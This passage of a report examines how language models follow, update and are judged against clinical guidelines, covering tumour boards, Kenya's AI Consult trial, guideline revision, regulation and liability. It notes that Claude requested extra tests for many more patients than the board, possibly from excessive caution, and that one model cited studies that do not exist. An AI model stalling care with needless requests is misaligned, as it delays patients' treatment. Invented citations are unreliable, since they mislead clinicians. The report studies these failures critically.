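| Colorectal | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Yes | 85% |
| Colorectal | MedGemma 27B (2025) | No | 70% to 74% |

Claude's low agreement came largely from asking for more tests, which it did for 22 of the 50 bile duct patients, compared with three for the board. The researchers suggest this may have been excessive caution, but no tissue sample had confirmed the diagnosis in 19 of the patients, so some of the requests may have been reasonable. The board's decisions also dated from 2022 and 2023. A model from 2026 could disagree with them because the standard of care had changed, and the study would count that as a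 mismatch.

The patients' outcomes are more informative, though the numbers are tiny. The board recommended surgery for four bile duct patients when GPT-5.4 advised against it or recommended more tests first. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of them, and both were alive at follow-up. In the other two, the surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the cancer. One of these patients had serious complications, and both later died. Avoiding all four operations would have spared two patients fruitless surgery and probably denied the other two the chance of a cure. Nobody knows how the four would have fared with other treatment.

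In the Ankara study, two senior members of the board rated the safety of the models' recommendations without knowing which model had written them. They rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe and 2.3% harmful, compared with about 62% safe and 12% to 15% harmful for MedGemma. But they also rated 81.7% of Gemini's recommendations as fully matching the board's decision, close to the share they rated safe. The safety ratings may therefore mostly reflect agreement with the board, which is a risk when board members assess alternatives to their own decisions.

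Neither the guideline nor the board's decision is a good enough reference alone. A guideline may permit several options or give no advice for a complicated patient. A board's decision may reflect an unrecorded fact, or merely the habits of one hospital. Researchers could learn more by giving specialists from other hospitals the full record and both plans, unlabelled. The board would need to record its reasons for any departure when it makes the decision, and the researchers would follow the patients afterwards.

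### Learning from what happened to patients

Kaul and Khurshid object to both references. They argue that developers train and test medical models on guidelines, publications and doctors' opinions, and neglect what happened to real patients after treatment. In their survey of training data, the only models that learned from treatment outcomes were fairly small models that were trained on electronic health records to predict sequences of medical events and don't use language. A systematic review by other researchers had collected 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine and classed 789 of them as involving treatment. Among those 789, Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes.

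Their main example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and swollen legs, based on a case report from 2021. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling. Furosemide, which she took for the swelling, makes the body lose water and potassium, and it had worsened her low potassium, for which she took a supplement. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade: one drug causes a symptom, and somebody treats the symptom with another drug. She also often missed doses, and a scan showed that her heart was pumping less well than before. Her physician's plan differed sharply from the one OpenEvidence gave for the same case:

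| | Physician | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Stopped it and gave losartan instead | Suggested considering sacubitril-valsartan |
| Furosemide | Reduced the dose | Increased the dose |
| Metoprolol, twice a day | Changed to a once-daily form | Suggested the same form, but not to reduce her tablets |
| Further drugs | None | An SGLT2 inhibitor and spironolactone |

The physician's plan worked. OpenEvidence's plan, which it described as "guideline-directed", left a patient who already missed doses with more medication to take. Two versions of ChatGPT for health professionals also failed to identify the cascade, though their answers did treat the missed doses as important.

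The case illustrates well how a plan can address the diagnosis and neglect the patient, but it is weaker evidence that guidelines were to blame. American heart failure guidelines advise against diltiazem once the heart's pumping has weakened this much, so a careful reading would have led to stopping the drug causing the swelling. The physician also treated her before the main guidelines made SGLT2 inhibitors a standard treatment for this type of heart failure, which may explain part of the difference. And doctors are more likely to publish a case when an unusual decision turns out well.

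Finding the answer didn't require outcome records either, because swelling is a known side effect of diltiazem and pharmacology texts describe prescribing cascades. The models were probably trained on both facts but failed to connect them. Prompting them to check whether any current drug could be causing each symptom might help as much as new training data.

In a second example, a 28-year-old woman had repeated attacks of pancreatitis and a variant of uncertain significance in the gene linked to cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved use, and the attacks stopped. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and ran it through two automatic checks that Google had used for AMIE's medication questions. Given the official drug label, Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer, as did newer versions, including Gemini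 3.1 Pro.

When the researchers attached the published case report, Gemini correctly chose "effective, with low certainty". They then asked about an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Gemini still had the report but answered "ineffective", so it wasn't simply copying the report's conclusion. The failure came from treating a drug's label as a complete account of what the drug can do. Labels list approved uses, and in some fields 30% to 80% of prescribing falls outside them. But a better document fixed the problem here, which supports wider retrieval more than training on outcomes.

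Kaul and Khurshid also note that following a guideline can help protect an American doctor against a malpractice claim, though departing from one does not in itself prove malpractice. They worry that models built around guidelines will give answers that are easy to defend but not the best for the patient. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to prefer such answers.

### Why recorded outcomes can mislead

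Patient records show what happened after treatment, not what would have happened without it. Doctors tend to give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so a treatment that helps can look harmful. This is called confounding by indication. In this invented example, the treatment lowers the risk of death for everyone:

| Patients | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
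| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

A model that learned only from the bottom row would advise against the treatment. An analyst can compare patients who were equally ill if the records show how ill each one was. But if the doctor judged severity from how the patient looked and never wrote it down, more records of the same kind will not reveal it.

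The breathing-support study probably includes real cases of good care that departed from the recommendation. The combined system recommended high-flow oxygen for 205 patients. Of the 188 who received it, 24.5% later needed a breathing tube, compared with nine of the 17 (52.9%) who had the mask instead. The researchers report this as a 97% relative increase in risk over the group's overall rate. But clinicians may have chosen the mask for those 17 because they were visibly struggling or had a condition that Claude overlooked. The statistical model balances the patients on measured differences and tries to correct for unmeasured ones, but the researchers warn that confounding may remain. With only 17 patients, the true rate in such a group could also be anywhere from about 31% to 74%.

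A model would also have trouble learning to recognize prescribing cascades this way. Doctors often give furosemide for swollen legs, so a model trained to predict their next prescription would learn the cascade as normal practice. To avoid this, it would have to estimate what happens to similar patients when the doctor instead stops the drug causing the swelling, which is a much harder problem.

Kaul and Khurshid anticipate some of this. They propose training models on long-term patient records but testing them on the results of randomised trials, which avoid confounding by indication. That is the right kind of check, provided the results weren't in the model's training data, a risk they acknowledge. But trials often exclude frail patients and those with several illnesses, for whom departing from the guideline is most often justified. A model could therefore predict trial results well and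 still be wrong about an 87-year-old on five drugs.

They recommend a gradual shift and accept that most hospital databases aren't ready for training on this scale. Their long-term aim is for AI to help write guidelines as well as read them. Outcome data are a poor basis for letting a model overrule a guideline at the bedside. For now, they seem more useful for finding groups of patients in whom a recommendation performs badly, so that researchers can run a trial or a panel can reconsider the recommendation.

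### Testing whether a model applies a rule too rigidly

The tumour-board studies suggest that models may apply familiar rules too rigidly. In the Ankara study, the board chose monitoring for 84 patients. MedGemma, on its more predictable setting, recommended chemotherapy around surgery for 49 of them (58%), while Gemini recommended it for only eight. Chemotherapy after bowel cancer surgery is a common rule, and MedGemma seems to have applied it to many patients the board thought could do without it. Gemini had the guideline in its prompt and MedGemma did not, so supplying the text may have made the advice less rigid. But the models also differ in other ways, so the study can't show whether the prompt caused the difference.

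Gemini advised palliative chemotherapy for six of the nine patients for whom the board recommended surgery or another procedure. In the liver study, GPT-5.4 similarly ruled out treatment intended to make surgery possible for three patients whose cancer had spread, while the board wanted to treat them and then reconsider an operation. "Cancer that has spread is incurable" is a good rule for most patients, but it's wrong for some, and applying it too early can remove their only chance of a cure.

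These examples don't prove rigid reasoning, because the patients differed in many ways and the boards may have been too optimistic. A controlled test would use pairs of vignettes that differ in only one fact. The ivacaftor experiment came close by changing the likely cause of the pancreatitis.

The scoring needs care as well. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, about work in Japan, suggests that high quality can mean telling exceptions from regular cases, and gives the example of aspirin after a heart attack. Suppose that one patient in ten is allergic to aspirin. A careful doctor gives it to the other nine, and a rigid model gives it to all ten:

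| How the scorer treats the allergic patient | Careful doctor | Rigid model |
|---|---|---|
| Expects aspirin for everyone | 90% | 100% |
| Leaves the allergic patient out | 100% | 100% |
| Expects no aspirin for the allergic patient | 100% | 90% |

The rigid model scores higher under the simplest rule and ties under the next, even though it gave a patient a drug that could kill. Even the last rule makes this error look small. A useful test would report results for exceptions separately, since the rigid model scores 0% on them.

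The test should also include pairs in which the changed fact makes no difference, such as a patient's job or a mild allergy to an unrelated drug. Otherwise a model could score well by departing from the guideline whenever a case looks unusual. Shen and colleagues' counterfactual training questions lacked such pairs. Some pairs should also give a poor reason for departing from the guideline, such as a patient who insists on antibiotics for a mild red eye, to test whether the model mistakes a patient's request for a clinical reason.

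## Keeping clinical systems current in practice

A clinic that has tested a model carefully has to repeat some of the testing whenever a guideline changes. How much depends on where the software keeps its medical advice. AI Consult is a useful example because its developers published its instructions. It checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The published studies of it used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

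### How Kenyan guidance reaches the model

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Whenever the officer completes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. The officer can choose whether to open a yellow alert but must read a red one before continuing, and can still overrule it.

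*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda wrote summaries of local guidance into the prompt for AI Consult, which does not search for guidelines itself. The treatment prompt gives fluid volumes for dehydrated children and lists nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as the first antibiotics for a urinary infection. It advises against starting with co-trimoxazole because that drug is used in managing tuberculosis, which a model trained mostly on American and European text could easily miss. For anything the summaries leave out, GPT-4o has to rely on what it learned in training.

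Penda already had decision trees for some common conditions. These trees and other quality work had raised adherence to national guidelines from about 40% to over 90% within a year. The language model was meant to cover the many situations that had no tree.

### One guideline change, step by step

If Kenya's health ministry replaced nitrofurantoin with another drug, someone at Penda would first have to notice. This should be a named person's job. If that person is away, or follows only some of the bodies that Penda relies on, none of the later steps will happen.

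A clinician then has to find all the advice the revision affects. Nitrofurantoin appears in three places in the published prompts: the list of local guidelines, a worked example of a good treatment plan, and a worked example in the separate prompt that checks diagnoses. A search for the drug's name would find all three but miss a passage that mentioned only "standard treatment".

Whoever edits the prompts has to change all of these passages. If an old example stays in, it will contradict the new rule. In a system that retrieves documents, the maintainers also have to remove the old edition, since models tend to follow whichever one they get. The software supplier can make mistakes too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that a configuration error during their trial of AI Consult gave the tool to some clinicians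 who were not supposed to have it.

The next step is retesting. Testers need cases where the right answer has changed and cases where it hasn't, and they have to correct the outdated answers in their own test set. The most likely mistake is to check only the new rule. AI Consult has a "shadow mode", in which it analyses real visits without showing anyone its alerts. Penda used this mode to compare groups of clinicians, but testers could also use it to try out a new prompt before anyone relies on it.

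Managers then have to tell clinicians what changed. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, so they had probably learned what triggers one. After a revision, the same clinicians might keep prescribing nitrofurantoin out of habit and think the tool was broken when it flagged the prescription.

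Finally, the software should store the guideline edition, the prompt version, the exact model and the time with every answer. Penda could then find the patients who received outdated advice. Agweyu and colleagues used a version-controlled prompt. They report using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong, and a log of each answer would show which. The system also needs retesting when the model changes, even if every guideline stays the same.

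### Whether models could speed up the guideline itself

These steps begin only when a guideline comes out, and by then its authors may have spent years catching up with the evidence. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could help. The test used Onkopedia's guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. Onkopedia is the guideline portal of cancer and blood specialists in German-speaking countries. The edition in force dated from 2021. Work on a revision had started in February 2024, and the drafts were confidential.

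In August 2025 the researchers gave the 2021 text to two models with web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and asked them to propose updates. The official revision appeared in October. Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in it and scored the models' proposals, counting a partial match as half:

| Subject | Changes | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
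| Classification and biology | 3 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| First treatment | 8 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Treatment after relapse | 6 | 66.7% | 50% |
| Special situations | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 30 | 40% | 36.7% |

Both models found the long-term results of an important drug trial but missed a change in the role of scans in staging and new evidence about radiation dose. A third specialist, who did not know which model had written which proposals, gave the two models similar scores of 38.3% and 35%.

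The proposals also contained errors, 62 from o4-mini-high and 36 from Gemini. o4-mini-high cited 12 studies that do not exist. It reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its draft, but only 5 of 13 in the second. Both models overstated evidence. For example, they predicted that a newer drug combination would replace the established one, whereas the committee offered both as options. In a guideline for German-speaking countries, they also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the standard of care. About a fifth of the sources that each model cited were news reports.

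The 40% score measures agreement with the committee, which may have overlooked some sound proposals. The revision was also a near-complete rewrite, which made it harder to predict than a routine update. Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, which may do considerably better.

The models did much better on narrower tasks. Given only the names of 80 well-known studies, o4-mini-high correctly found 99.2% of the requested details. The two models also checked 28 recently updated Onkopedia guidelines and found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline, along with some substantive errors. One was a mistake in the formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could make a high-risk patient look low-risk. Checking each guideline cost less than 50 cents, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the results. Nobody reread the guidelines in full, so it is unclear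 how many errors the models missed.

The human revision took 20 months from the nomination of experts to publication. Models could probably shorten the searching, data extraction and proofreading, but Knauer and colleagues did not measure any time saved. Much of the delay has other causes. NICE revised its living COVID-19 guidelines one recommendation at a time, and updates took only 29 days on average. Knauer and colleagues think models may be more useful for small updates like these, but they have not tested this yet.

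### Better advice and patients' health

Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians in January 2025. The paper by Korom and colleagues gives the size of the study as 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the results for March and April, with error rates worked out from the published reductions:

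| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with it | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The tool had much less effect in its first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Many clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

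The physicians judged written records, so more thorough notes may have made the care look better than it was. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

The study could not show the improvement in patients' health that fewer errors should bring. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

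Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with patients' health as the main outcome. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in the analysis. The researchers followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

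The direction probably changed because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

The evidence on the quality of care is mixed as well. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to rate the treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had AI Consult (odds ratio 1.71). But the trial found no clear improvement on the measures closest to guideline adherence, such as the correct use of antibiotics and malaria drugs or the treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, such as the 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison.

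Even if adherence improved, the effect on patients might not show up within 14 days. Nearly 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, and the benefits of treating high blood pressure take years to appear. Some benefits are also rare. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A trial would need very many patients to measure the effect of such cases.

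### A tumour board whose models had no guidelines to read

AI Consult at least gives its model a summary of local guidance. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, without such a summary. Both ran on an ordinary laptop, which kept patients' data inside the hospital in Mainz, Germany. The researchers prompted the models to rely first on the German guideline, then on the European one, and to use the American one only as a supplement, but did not give them the text of any of the three.

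Ranking guidelines helps only if the model has accurate information about what each one recommends. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, small models rarely named the right guideline, so a citation from memory is weak evidence that a model is using the right document.

The tumour board discussed 17 patients as usual and looked at the models' advice only after reaching a decision:

| Result | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
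|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Put the same treatment first | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Specialists' ratings that saw a possible hazard | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |

GPT-OSS gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more tests for the seven patients where its answer differed on whether to aim for a cure. Both models also made basic errors, such as mistaking a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour.

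The board changed one of its 17 recommendations after Gemma flagged an unexpected scan finding that nobody had followed up. This was useful, but it came from the patient's record and had little to do with guidelines. Buhr and colleagues do not report what the follow-up found, so it is unclear whether the patient benefited.

### When regulators check an update

Whether anyone outside the hospital reviews an update depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In the United States, federal law exempts software that meets four conditions:

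1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

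The wording on guidelines comes from Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 but kept the four conditions for exemption. According to the training provider CITI Program, the new guidance's examples of exempt software include tools that match patients' records to guidelines.

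The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that the FDA previously expected a list of options, which critics said forced developers to invent choices where guidelines pointed to one best path. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. It does not define that phrase, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The lack of a definition could cause trouble where guidelines disagree, or where a developer treats a weak recommendation as the only reasonable choice.

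JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA also dropped two considerations that used to count against an exemption under the third condition: the urgency of the decision and automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made these changes without public comment and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

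The fourth condition is probably the hardest for language models to meet. A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a clinician needs something independent to check, ideally the exact recommendation and its edition. AI Consult's prompts call for a reason but not a citation. An American version might have to add citations.

If software is exempt from FDA device regulation, its developer can add a new guideline immediately, and the FDA does not check whether the developer has done so. The developer of a regulated device generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, American law has let developers agree on a change plan with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the developer will test them. It could, for instance, cover a new threshold from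 a named medical society. A revision that extended the software to a new group of patients might still need a separate review.

European law brings more of this software under device rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software that checks patient data for drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device. EU law has no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The manufacturer must tell this body about planned substantial changes, which may require another assessment.

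The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be reassessed after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the developer specified in the original assessment, much like an American change plan. These provisions do not yet apply to medical devices.

### Following or rejecting AI advice in court

If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician met the standard of care. In American malpractice cases, expert witnesses usually describe what a competent clinician would have done, and either side can use a guideline to support or challenge that testimony. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and whether that opinion is logical. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that guidelines cannot simply be equated with the medical standard. In all three countries,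 courts weigh guidelines as evidence alongside the facts of the case, and judge the clinician by the standard at the time of treatment.

There is little case law on advice from language models, but these principles suggest how a clinician's position would vary:

| AI advice | If the clinician follows it | If the clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the current guideline and suits the patient | Usually easy to defend | Needs a good reason, preferably in the record |
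| Matches a superseded guideline | Hard to defend if a competent clinician would have known about the revision | Current guideline supports the decision |
| Matches the guideline but misses a contraindication | Hard to defend if the fact was available | A justified departure |
| Departs from the guideline | Needs a reason beyond the software's advice | Guideline supports the decision, if it suits the patient |

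Stored alerts could become evidence for either side in a lawsuit. In the Kenyan trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had rejected the advice entirely in 232 cases, and the counts in the paper's flow diagram imply that the reviewers found only 18 of these rejections justified. A patient's lawyer could cite an alert that the clinician read and dismissed. But the reviewers also considered 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the same counts imply that clinicians were wrong to follow the advice in full 15 times, so accepting every alert would not protect a clinician either. Briefly recording why an alert was overruled would help both the clinician and anyone who later reviews the tool.

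Hospitals and developers may also be liable if they leave an old guideline in a system. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing update if the update was needed for safety and within the manufacturer's control. Courts have not yet decided whether an outdated recommendation counts as this kind of defect. In such a case, the patient's lawyers would want to know which edition of the guideline the software was using on the day of the consultation.
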